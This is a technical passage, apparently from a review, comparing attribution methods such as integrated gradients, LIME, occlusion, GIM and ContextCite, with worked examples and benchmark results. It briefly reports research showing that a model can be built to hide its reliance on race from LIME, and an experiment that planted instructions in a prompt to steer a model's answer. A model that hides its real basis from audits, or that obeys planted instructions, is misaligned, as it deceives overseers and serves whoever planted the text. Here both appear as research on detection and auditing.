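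Clark and colleagues did not run a sufficiency test on the second group. Such a test might expose the problem if IG's top pixels were mostly watermark. But the watermark covers 12 percent of the image and receives only about 20 percent of the total importance in those networks, so the top pixels may well include enough of the animal for IG to pass.

They conclude that attributions depend mainly on how much a structure stands out. That conclusion is too strong for the third group of networks, whose accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the photographs carried the unfamiliar watermark. The watermark did affect those networks, so a high score for it may be partly faithful. The study also used one type of network and default settings, did not test LIME, and did not control the information in the animals themselves. Its results are still a good reason not to treat a highlighted watermark as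 proof of a shortcut. A more direct check is to add and remove the watermark across many images and record the predictions.

A feature can also be useful to a model without predicting the class. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which uses $x_2$ to remove the noise from $x_1$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor. Masking it damages the prediction, so a high score for it is faithful to the model, but that score would mislead someone looking for evidence of the class.

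### A different baseline can reverse the ranking

Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The networks were just as accurate, but in the first two groups IG now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present.

IG's formula may explain this. It multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so a pixel that equals the baseline scores zero however much the network relies on it. The usual baseline is all zeros, which meant a black image before the inversion, far from the bright watermark, and a white image afterwards, close to it.

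A two-pixel model shows how strong the effect can be. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$, which measures how much brighter the left pixel is than the right, and let the input be (0.9, 0.2).

| Baseline | Left pixel | Right pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| White (1, 1) | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Both attributions are complete, but they rank the pixels in opposite orders. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is near zero, but the output is zero for both baselines here, so their recommendation doesn't favor either one.

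A sufficiency test wouldn't settle which ranking is better either, because each ranking scores higher when the test uses its own baseline as the filling. With a black filling, keeping the left pixel gives 0.9 and keeping the right one gives −0.2, so the ranking from the black baseline scores higher. With a white filling, the same two sets give −0.1 and 0.8, so the ranking from the white baseline does.

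Defenders of IG can reply that the baseline is part of the question, since "Why this output, compared with a black image?" and "Why this output, compared with a white image?" have different correct answers. That is sound, but it means anyone who publishes an IG map must state the baseline and explain the choice. One can also average over several baselines, which gives (0.4, 0.3) here. The baseline can't be dropped, because Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness without a fixed baseline leads to a contradiction. A single list of scores can't add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ for every $x'$ unless the model is constant.

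### Noisy gradients and wrong signs

A function can have steep slopes without changing much. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) + 0.01\sin\!\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big).$$

The second term changes the output by at most 0.01 but can shift each feature's gradient by up to 10. IG averages gradients along a line, which often cancels such ripples, but not on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two features are always equal there, so the ripple's slope stays at its maximum. IG therefore gives 10.5 to the first feature and −9.5 to the second. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, although each feature alone produces an output of about 0.5.

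Sufficiency tests can detect noise of this kind when it changes the ranking. If a third feature added 2 to the output, IG would rank it below the first feature, and keeping one feature at a time would expose the mistake. The usual remedy is SmoothGrad, a 2017 method that averages gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 would remove almost all of the ripple's effect in this example.

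Real networks are less extreme, and the path average doesn't consistently make IG steadier than the plain gradient. OpenXAI, a project that compares attribution methods on tabular data, has a leaderboard that reports how much explanations change relative to small changes in the input. The scale is logarithmic, and values near zero are better. IG did better than the gradient on credit data (3.16 against 4.06) but worse on synthetic data (8.14 against 7.58).

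A ranking can also put an influential feature first but get the direction of its effect wrong. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) checks for this by masking the feature with the largest absolute score. If that score is positive, masking the feature should lower the model's confidence, so a rise counts as a violation. Integrated gradients had violations in 4 percent of cases on a model that answers questions about images, but in 23 percent on a convolutional text model. Violations became more common for almost all methods as the researchers added layers.

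In one experiment, Liu and colleagues grouped explanations by how often they had the wrong sign and found that sufficiency scores were nearly the same in every group. They suspect that masking many tokens at once hides a mistake about the first one.

Violations can occur even when the attributions are correct. For $f = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5x_1x_2$ with input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, IG correctly assigns 0.25 to each feature. Masking either one raises the output from 0.5 to 1, because each feature raises the output on its own but lowers it when the other is present. Masking the top feature takes only one extra run, so it is an easy check to make before telling someone that a word or region supported the prediction.

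### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps do this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working backwards, and recomputed the maps after each step. In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

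Randomizing the later layers changed the plain gradient's maps a lot but barely changed those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. IG was in between. Its maps still showed the outline of the object, and their measured similarity to the originals depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores.

The image's outline appears in the IG map, even if the gradients are random, because IG multiplies them by the difference between the image and the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that other methods meeting their conditions, including completeness, may share gradient × input's tendency to act like an edge detector, because these methods give similar scores on nearly linear models.

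Later researchers questioned how much the randomisation test proves. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of task confounds its results. If the object is the only structure in an image, a sensible map of almost any network will show the object, so two maps can look alike even when the networks differ. Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that randomising the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. Strong activations in those earlier layers are likely to keep influencing the output, so a faithful map should not change completely. Binder's group also found that noisy maps do well on the test because one noisy map does not resemble another.

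Passing this test is therefore weak evidence for a method, while a map that doesn't change at all is a serious warning. A sufficiency test may miss this problem. If most of an image's edges belong to the object, an edge filter would rank the object's pixels highest, and those pixels could preserve the prediction even though the filter doesn't use the network. Comparing a method's score with the scores of an edge filter and random rankings would show how much the network's gradients contribute.

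### A theorem about nearby behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods including IG, inferring from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output can be no better than guessing. People often read positive scores this way.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG qualifies because the gradient of such a sum separates in the same way. For these models both conditions together fix the scores:

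$$a_j = f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j).$$

Two further assumptions are that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with the baseline outside the range of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to extend any local behaviour with straight-line pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

A feature can have the same integrated gradients (IG) score in two models that respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose each model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5, while model B's rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then falls to 0.5. The IG score is 0.5 in both, but a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's.

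A user who sees only the score must treat both models alike. Suppose the user answers "falling" with probability $q$ whenever the score is 0.5. The answer is right for B with probability $q$ and for A with probability $1 - q$. These probabilities add up to 1 for any $q$, as they would if the user ignored the score and tossed a weighted coin. The theorem extends this result to any pair of local behaviours a user might want to tell apart.

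This is a worst-case result, since it requires the user to be right about every model that fits the description. The methods might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a second theorem, about averages over polynomial models, and with experiments on eight datasets. In the experiments, complete and linear methods also failed to identify local behaviour reliably.

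IG measures each feature's share of the change from the baseline, and the theorem doesn't show that this measurement is wrong or that IG's top features are insufficient. In a model that sums a separate function of each feature, keeping the features with the highest signed IG scores gives the highest possible output, however many features are kept. A and B both pass a sufficiency test because keeping the only feature reproduces the output exactly, so the test can't detect this weakness.

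For small changes to the input, the gradient distinguishes A from B. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. For example, a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help needs the model to be run at several higher incomes, and doesn't need an attribution. Occlusion and LIME with on-off masking are not complete in general, but they also can't distinguish A from B, because they run the model only at 0 and 1, where A and B agree.

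### LIME's random samples, kernel and segments

LIME draws its masks at random, so a second run with a different seed can return different weights. In the simplified version used for the four-feature model, where each feature is present half the time, the exact weights are 0.3 for feature 1 and 0.2 for feature 3. With $N$ samples, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of about $0.51/\sqrt{N}$. LIME would therefore rank the two features in the wrong order in about one run in six with 25 samples, about one in 40 with 100 samples, and almost never with 1,000.

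This error comes entirely from interactions between features. The model always returns the same output for the same mask, so if it only added up its features, a modest number of samples would recover the weights exactly. In the four-feature model, the linear surrogate leaves a third of the variance unexplained, and how that remainder distorts the weights depends on which masks are sampled. When the linear fit is poor, LIME's weights are therefore inaccurate and also vary from one sample to another.

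Fixing LIME's random seed makes the result repeatable but not more accurate. S-LIME, a 2021 variant by Zhengze Zhou, Giles Hooker and Fei Wang, uses a statistical test to decide how many samples a stable explanation needs. A sufficiency test detects instability only if someone repeats it over several seeds and the features that swap places affect the prediction differently. If two redundant words swap places, the explanation changes but the sufficiency score stays the same.

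Taking more samples doesn't remove LIME's dependence on its kernel width, which can reverse the order of the two pairs in the four-feature model. Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg analysed the version of LIME for tabular data in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020). They found that LIME's weights are proportional to the model's gradient for linear models, but that a bad choice of settings can make LIME miss important features. Reporting results for several widths would at least show readers whether the ranking depends on the choice.

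For images, LIME's features are superpixels, so the ranking also depends on the software that divides the image. Suppose the four features are image patches. When they are separate, patches 1 and 2 tie for first with weights of 0.3 each. If the software merges patches 3 and 4, the merged patch adds 0.4 to the output whenever it is present, so it ranks first with a weight of 0.4, even though the model and image are the same.

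This change affects the result of a sufficiency test, but doesn't always worsen it. The merged patch alone gives an output of 0.4, less than the 0.6 from patch 1. Adding patch 1 to the merged patch raises the output to 1, which the original ranking couldn't reach with three patches. Merging features that work together can therefore improve a ranking, but LIME can't separate a bird's head from the sky behind it if one segment contains both.

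LIME also learns from masked copies of an input that may be unlike the model's training data, so its weights can describe behaviour that ordinary inputs never trigger. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can build a model that relies on a sensitive feature such as race and hides this from LIME. A sufficiency test that uses similar masks has the same weakness. Training the model on masked inputs, as with the BERT classifiers, helps with accidental errors. More realistic replacements for the missing features help with both accidental errors and deliberate hiding.

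### Models with known weights

If the true weights are known, one can check a ranking without masking features. The simplest approach is to generate data from chosen weights and train a model on it, but the model may not use those weights. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the labels depend on features A and B, but an accurate model may rely on C and D, which are correlated with A and B. An explanation that correctly attributes the model's predictions to C and D would then fail a comparison with the weights used to generate the data.

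To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues generate data in well-separated clusters with independent features and a fixed set of influential features in each cluster. They prove that any accurate model must then follow the intended weights. Their project also includes logistic regression models trained on real data, whose weights one can read directly. These are the results for one such dataset on OpenXAI's leaderboard:

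| Method | Rank correlation with true weights | Change when important features are perturbed (higher is better) | Change when unimportant features are perturbed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.297 | 0.391 |
| IG | 1.000 | 0.297 | 0.392 |
| Gradient × input | 0.281 | 0.395 | 0.193 |

The last column is close to a sufficiency score because its test disturbs everything except the top features. The method that agreed least with the true weights was clearly the best of the three by that measure.

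This is because a feature's weight is different from its contribution to the output. Suppose a linear model has weights 3 and 1, and the input is (0.1, 1). The first feature has the larger weight but adds only 0.3 to the output, while the second adds 1. Ranking the first feature on top therefore scores better in a comparison with the weights but worse on a sufficiency test with a zero baseline.

IG's perfect correlation is suspicious. On logistic regression with a zero baseline, standard IG ranks features exactly as gradient × input does, because both multiply each weight by the feature's value and by a factor common to all features. The leaderboard's version matches the plain gradient instead, so it probably omits the multiplication by the input. Its result is therefore not evidence about IG as Sundararajan and colleagues defined it.

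**LIME against exact local weights.** *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, by Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, compares LIME and SHAP with the exact local weights of neural networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and behaves like a linear model within each, so software can extract the exact weights for the region that contains a given input. The researchers trained small networks with different numbers of regions on a German credit dataset. For 50 inputs, they compared the top five features according to the exact weights with the top five from LIME and SHAP.

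Agreement fell as the number of regions grew. With 634 regions, LIME's top five had the right feature in the right position only 12.8 percent of the time, and SHAP's 18.8 percent. A random order of 20 features would be right 5 percent of the time. The share of places where LIME and SHAP agreed with each other on feature, position and sign also fell, from 82 percent with 11 regions to 24 percent with 634.

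The most complex networks were overfitted. Sun and colleagues noticed this from about 150 regions upwards, so the worst figures describe models that few people would choose to use. Using the exact weights as the reference is also a problem, because within a region they are the gradient. The plain gradient therefore always counts as perfect, even for the saturated one-input network, where it gives the only feature a score of zero. LIME is designed to cover a wider neighbourhood, which partly explains why it disagrees with the slope at one point.

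Interactions between features can't explain all of LIME's ranking errors either. Across ten datasets, LIME's weighted rank correlation with the exact ranking ranged from 0.56 to almost 1 for ReLU networks, but only from −0.04 to 0.58 for generalised additive models. These models add up one smooth curve per feature, with no interactions, so LIME must have had trouble with the curves or with its default settings. For high-risk decisions, Sun and colleagues recommend models with readable weights, which need no such approximation.

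### How often the methods disagree

When the true weights are unknown, users often compare several methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including IG and LIME, on tables, text and images.

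For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10 percent of the time among the top 11 words, which make up about a quarter of a typical text. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95 percent of their top features, but both scored the same predefined segments, and their top features can't differ much when an image has few segments. IG and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

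Overlap can also overstate agreement when a dataset has few features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on a dataset with only seven, where two random sets of five would share 71 percent of their members on average.

Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. IG and occlusion rank the four-feature model's pairs in opposite orders, and both are correct by their own definitions. On the tabular data, IG agreed well with gradient × input, and the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, but agreement between these two groups was much lower. The first two methods multiply by the feature's value and the other two don't, so much of the disagreement probably arises because one group measures contributions and the other measures slopes.

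Even a single method can rank features differently after a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use the features differently. If one model relies on income and another on a nearly identical measure of wealth, faithful rankings for the two models must differ, so they can't be stable. Leaving income and wealth unordered would avoid this conflict, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

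Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. A sufficiency test would be a better basis for choosing if they want a small set of features that preserves the prediction. It may not settle the choice, because both rankings can pass if features are redundant.

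## Large language models: which parts of a prompt suffice for the same answer

A classifier returns a confidence for each class, but a large language model writes its answer one token at a time, so sufficiency tests usually measure how well the selected tokens preserve the log-probability of the original answer. In tests on language models, the top tokens from integrated gradients (IG) usually preserve less of the output than those from newer gradient methods. LIME's sufficiency scores are often good, but they sometimes improve when the model gets worse.

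### Preserving an answer instead of a class

A prompt often contains a question and material for answering it, such as web pages an assistant has retrieved. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this material the context and divide it into sources. A source can be a word, sentence, paragraph or whole document, but they mostly use sentences.

The model gives each next token a probability that depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole answer $R$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

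$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_i \log p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}),$$

where $C$ is the context, $Q$ the question and $r_i$ the $i$-th token of the answer. If $C_S$ is the context with only the top sources kept, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_S, Q).$$

A lower score is still better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the top sources and measure the same difference, which is the counterpart of comprehensiveness. For both scores, the tester appends the original answer to the shortened prompt and reads off the probabilities of the answer's tokens in one run, so the model doesn't have to write anything new.

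The logarithm matters because long answers have tiny probabilities. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, and keeping only the top sources lowers each to 0.8. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.12 to 0.012. The difference is only 0.11, but the answer has become about ten times less likely. The difference in natural logarithms is 2.36, or 0.12 per token.

This score depends on the exact wording. A shortened prompt may lead the model to write "It opened in 1902" instead of "The museum opened in 1902", which lowers the log-probability of the original sentence even though both sentences mean the same thing. One remedy is to score only the part that matters, here the year. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this for any selected statement, using the probability of its tokens given the answer up to that point. But the earlier part of the answer then remains in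 the model's input. If the next statement is "so it is more than a century old", it will remain likely even with every source masked, because the previous sentence contains the year.

### Two documents with the same fact

Suppose an assistant retrieves three documents to answer "When did the museum open?" Documents A and B both give the year, 1902. Document C describes the building but gives no date. With invented figures, the probability of the answer "1902" might be:

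| Documents kept | Probability | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| C and one of A or B | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| A and B | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| A alone or B alone | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| C alone | 0.06 | 2.76 |
| None | 0.04 | 3.17 |

Documents A and B each give the year, so either is enough for the model to give the same answer. But occlusion, usually called leave-one-out in work on prompts, ranks document C, a description of the building, first. Removing C lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.03, while removing A or B lowers it by only 0.01 because the other still gives the year. When only C is kept, the model has a 6 percent chance of giving the original answer.

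Duplicates also affect how many sources seem to matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a source relevant if removing it changes the response's probability by at least a factor of two, and they find that usually only a few sources are relevant. By that rule, none of the three documents is relevant, although removing both A and B makes the answer about 16 times less likely. This problem is probably common, because retrieved web pages often repeat each other.

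### Fitting a surrogate to the context

ContextCite avoids this mistake by applying LIME's approach to sources:

1. Draw random subsets of the sources, with every subset equally likely, and delete the other sources from the prompt.
2. Run the model on each shortened prompt and record the probability $p$ of the original answer.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
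4. Fit a linear surrogate with the lasso and use its weights as the attribution.

For the museum question, fitting all eight subsets without the lasso's penalty gives weights of 2.83 for A, 2.83 for B and 0.51 for C, so the two sufficient documents, A and B, now tie for first. The surrogate is still wrong about single removals. It predicts that removing A lowers the log-odds by 2.83, but the actual drop is 0.19. For removing both A and B, it predicts a drop of 5.66, close to the actual 5.70. *AttriBoT* (2024), which develops faster ways to compute leave-one-out scores, describes ContextCite as an approximation of those scores. When documents are duplicated, the surrogate's weights differ greatly from leave-one-out scores and better identify a small sufficient set.

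The lasso reduces the number of runs, because it works well when only a few sources matter. In one example, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed 32 shortened prompts to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. Their effects on the log-odds were roughly additive, so a linear surrogate fitted well. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to individual tokens, again with fewer shortened prompts than features.

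Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the top one, three or five sentences and measured the drop in log-probability. With only 32 shortened prompts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient size and similarity in meaning. As on the four-feature model, no ranking can beat leave-one-out when the test removes one sentence, so ContextCite can beat it only when the test removes three or five. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

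These are tests of removal. In the paper's closest test of sufficiency, Llama-3-8B answered each question again from the top sentences alone. The researchers kept 2 to 16 sentences on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, and 8 to 128 on Natural Questions. The new answers matched the correct ones better than the answers from the full context did. So a small part of the context was enough for good answers. But some of the answers must have changed for accuracy to rise, so the experiment doesn't show how often the top sentences reproduce the original answer.

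ContextCite also did well in tests where the researchers knew which source caused the answer. They planted instructions in the context that made the model give an undesirable answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted source first more than 95 percent of the time.

### What a 1,000-token prompt costs

The table covers a prompt of 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences. A forward pass counts as one unit and a backward pass as roughly two.

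| Method | Features | Passes through the model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1,000 tokens | 1,001 forward | 1,001 |
| Occlusion | 40 sentences | 41 forward | 41 |
| LIME, default 5,000 samples | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 forward | 5,000 |
| LIME, 3 samples per feature | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 forward | 3,000 |
| LIME, 3 samples per feature | 40 sentences | 120 forward | 120 |
| IG, 100 steps | 1,000 tokens | 100 forward, 100 backward | 300 |
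| Gradient × input | 1,000 tokens | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 |

The rate of three samples per feature comes from *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026). For 1,000 tokens, this gives 3,000 samples, which is fewer than LIME's default. With so few samples per weight, the ranking may depend noticeably on the random seed. They averaged their results over three seeds, which triples the computation.

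Using sentences instead of tokens as features cuts the compute for occlusion by a factor of about 24, but the result can't show which word in a sentence mattered. IG needs the same compute for any number of features, and its token scores can be added up into sentence scores without running the model again. It needs more memory than the other two methods because the forward pass has to store intermediate results for the backward pass.

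*AttriBoT* reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out attribution by scoring large parts of the context before smaller ones and by using a smaller model as a proxy for the target model. Smaller proxies produce attributions that agree less with the target model's.

IG also needs the model's gradients, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide. Occlusion and LIME need only the probability of the original answer. If the interface doesn't report that probability, a tester can request many answers to each shortened prompt and count how often the original one comes back, but this costs much more.

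### Gradients that vanish when sources agree

Redundant documents also cause problems inside the model. At each position, an attention layer scores every visible position, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 with softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values stored there. If the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, the output is 1. If one of the first two scores is removed, softmax shifts its weight to the other and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if both are removed.

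Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and show that it makes gradients vanish. If $a_j$ is the score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight and $g_j$ the effect of that weight on the model's output $z$, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

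When the positions that share nearly all the weight have equal effects, every term is close to zero, so the gradient misses influential scores, just as leave-one-out misses documents A and B. The researchers found self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three places:

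- It recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, which evens them out. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 normally give weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. At a temperature of 2 the weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the third position, whose value differs, counts for more and the gradient is larger.
- It holds constant the factor by which each normalisation layer rescales its input. Otherwise the layer partly makes up for any part that is missing by amplifying the rest.
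- It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If the quantities are $4x$ and $5x$ and $x = 3$, the product is 180, but gradient × input gives 360. IG gets 180 without a correction, because it averages the gradient along the path.

Edin and colleagues developed GIM mainly to find the internal components responsible for a behaviour, but they also tested it on input tokens. They used seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six datasets covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. They replaced tokens with the embedding of a blank space, starting with the lowest-ranked, and measured the average share of the output lost. These are the sufficiency scores on BoolQ, whose inputs average 1,184 tokens. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention, and it has no implementation for Gemma.

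| Model | Gradient × input | IG | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.60 | 0.11 | – | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | – | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Across all datasets, GIM had a better sufficiency score than IG in 41 of 42 comparisons. Against AttnLRP, it was better in 21 of 30, worse in five and tied in four. IG's results depended heavily on the model. It came close to GIM on the Gemma models, but on Qwen-2.5 1.5B its comprehensiveness was at most 0.03 on five of the six datasets, so removing its top tokens barely changed the model's prediction.

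Part of GIM's lead may come from the set-up. Its baseline is the same blank-space embedding that the test uses to replace removed parts of the prompt, and the researchers chose GIM's temperature using one of the test models and two of the test datasets. The correction for self-repair explains little of the improvement. On BoolQ with Llama-3.2 3B, removing it raises GIM's score only from 0.10 to 0.12 (lower is better), while removing the change to normalisation raises it to 0.58 and removing the halving raises it to 0.30. The normalisation change and the halving both come from earlier work.

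The scores aren't comparable with those from the ERASER benchmark. One reduced version of GIM scored 1.10, which means the output fell by more than its whole value, which is impossible for a probability.

### Explanations of pruned models

Tropeano and colleagues tested whether explanations from LIME and Kernel SHAP stay faithful when developers prune a model, removing parts of it to save memory and time. Kernel SHAP is similar to LIME but weights its samples so that the surrogate's coefficients estimate Shapley values. They removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five models (Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters), starting with the layers that changed their input least.

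The eight tasks covered multiple-choice science questions, yes/no questions, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another. All have a fixed list of possible answers, so the models worked much like classifiers. For 200 inputs per task, the researchers kept the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of tokens in turn and averaged the drops in confidence. Before pruning, 37 of the 40 LIME scores lay between 0.09 and 0.37. LIME scored better than Kernel SHAP on six of the eight tasks for both Llama-2 and Mistral.

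The table shows the results for Mistral with 0, 8 and 16 layers removed.

| Task | Accuracy | LIME sufficiency | Kernel SHAP sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.81, 0.80, 0.59 | 0.155, 0.160, 0.155 | 0.200, 0.205, 0.177 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.50, 0.48, 0.37 | 0.141, 0.147, 0.091 | 0.175, 0.177, 0.120 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.171, 0.182, 0.115 | 0.203, 0.213, 0.125 |
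| BoolQ (yes/no) | 0.84, 0.83, 0.50 | 0.145, 0.157, 0.053 | 0.175, 0.180, 0.004 |
| RTE (does it follow?) | 0.68, 0.68, 0.67 | 0.124, 0.120, 0.116 | 0.111, 0.093, 0.060 |
| TweetEval (sentiment) | 0.46, 0.48, 0.49 | 0.464, 0.221, −0.108 | 0.368, 0.203, −0.097 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | 0.86, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.111, 0.076, 0.069 | 0.119, 0.072, 0.059 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.69, 0.75, 0.52 | 0.126, 0.029, 0.005 | 0.137, 0.026, −0.010 |

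Removing half the layers improved most of the sufficiency scores, even where it severely reduced the model's accuracy. On BoolQ, Mistral's accuracy fell to 0.50, no better than chance, while LIME's sufficiency score improved from 0.145 to 0.053 (lower is better). Comprehensiveness also fell, from 0.344 to −0.003, so neither keeping only the top tokens nor removing them changed the prediction much.

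Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning tends to make explanations less faithful, mainly because comprehensiveness falls. They note that pruned models are also less confident, which lowers both faithfulness scores. They report no scores for random rankings, so it is hard to tell whether the explanations got worse or the model reacts less to its input. The explanations' agreement with words that people had marked as relevant changed little.

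The scores can also jump while accuracy stays the same. Removing one layer from Llama-3 left its accuracy on BoolQ at 0.82 but worsened LIME's sufficiency score from 0.127 to 0.349. Removing four layers brought the score back to 0.125. Such swings were common on sentiment tasks but absent from the science questions. The researchers suggest this is because sentiment labels have only one or two tokens, while the noise in individual tokens averages out over longer answers. If so, scores may be steadier for generated sentences than for one-word labels.

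None of these studies compares all three of IG, LIME and occlusion on generated text. Tropeano and colleagues used neither IG nor occlusion, Edin and colleagues left out perturbation methods because of the computation they require, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared a LIME-like surrogate with leave-one-out but not with IG. Combining their scores can't replace a direct comparison, because each study used different models, fillings and formulas.

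### Answers from memory and the empty-prompt control

A language model may be able to answer a question without the context. Given three documents about Paris and asked for the capital of France, it might answer "Paris" with a probability of 0.99, and with 0.98 when all three are masked. Any subset of the documents, including the empty one, is then sufficient for the same answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect an attribution method to credit no part of the context in such a case. Small scores would show this, but a sufficiency test uses only the order of the scores, which always puts some document first.

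The empty-prompt control detects the problem with one extra run. The tester masks the whole context, keeps the question and instructions, and measures the log-probability of the original answer. For the museum question, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.04, so the context matters. The tester can then report what share of the lost log-probability the top sources recover, as Carton and colleagues' normalised score does for classifiers. Document A alone recovers 98 percent and document C 13 percent. For the question about the capital of France, masking the context barely lowers the log-probability, so the sufficiency score should not count as evidence for any ranking.

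The question and instructions have to stay in the prompt because the answer depends on them too. Tropeano and colleagues scored and masked the tokens of the task prompt along with the text. When only 10 percent of the tokens remain, the instruction to choose between "positive" and "negative" may be gone, and a drop in the model's confidence may then reflect the missing instruction more than missing evidence.

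The control also detects models that give the same answer regardless of the input. On SST-2, Llama-2's accuracy was 0.494 before pruning and 0.491 at 15 of the 16 pruning levels. A model that gives every sentence the same label would produce a pattern like this if the two classes were roughly balanced. With eight layers removed, LIME's sufficiency score was −0.081, which looks excellent. An empty-prompt run would show whether the model's answer depended on the sentence.

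The control result needs careful interpretation whether the probability is high or low. A low probability on the empty prompt doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned the fact. If the original answer was "According to the first document, the museum opened in 1902", the first few words are unlikely when the prompt contains no documents, even if the model has learned the date. Scoring only the year reduces this problem.

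A high probability also doesn't prove that the model ignored the context. Memory and a document can each be sufficient for the answer, like the two features of the OR model. A tester can find out which one the model follows by changing the fact instead of masking it, for example by replacing 1902 with 1911 in both A and B. If the answer changes to 1911, the model was using the documents. If the tester changed only A, the answer might stay at 1902 because of B.
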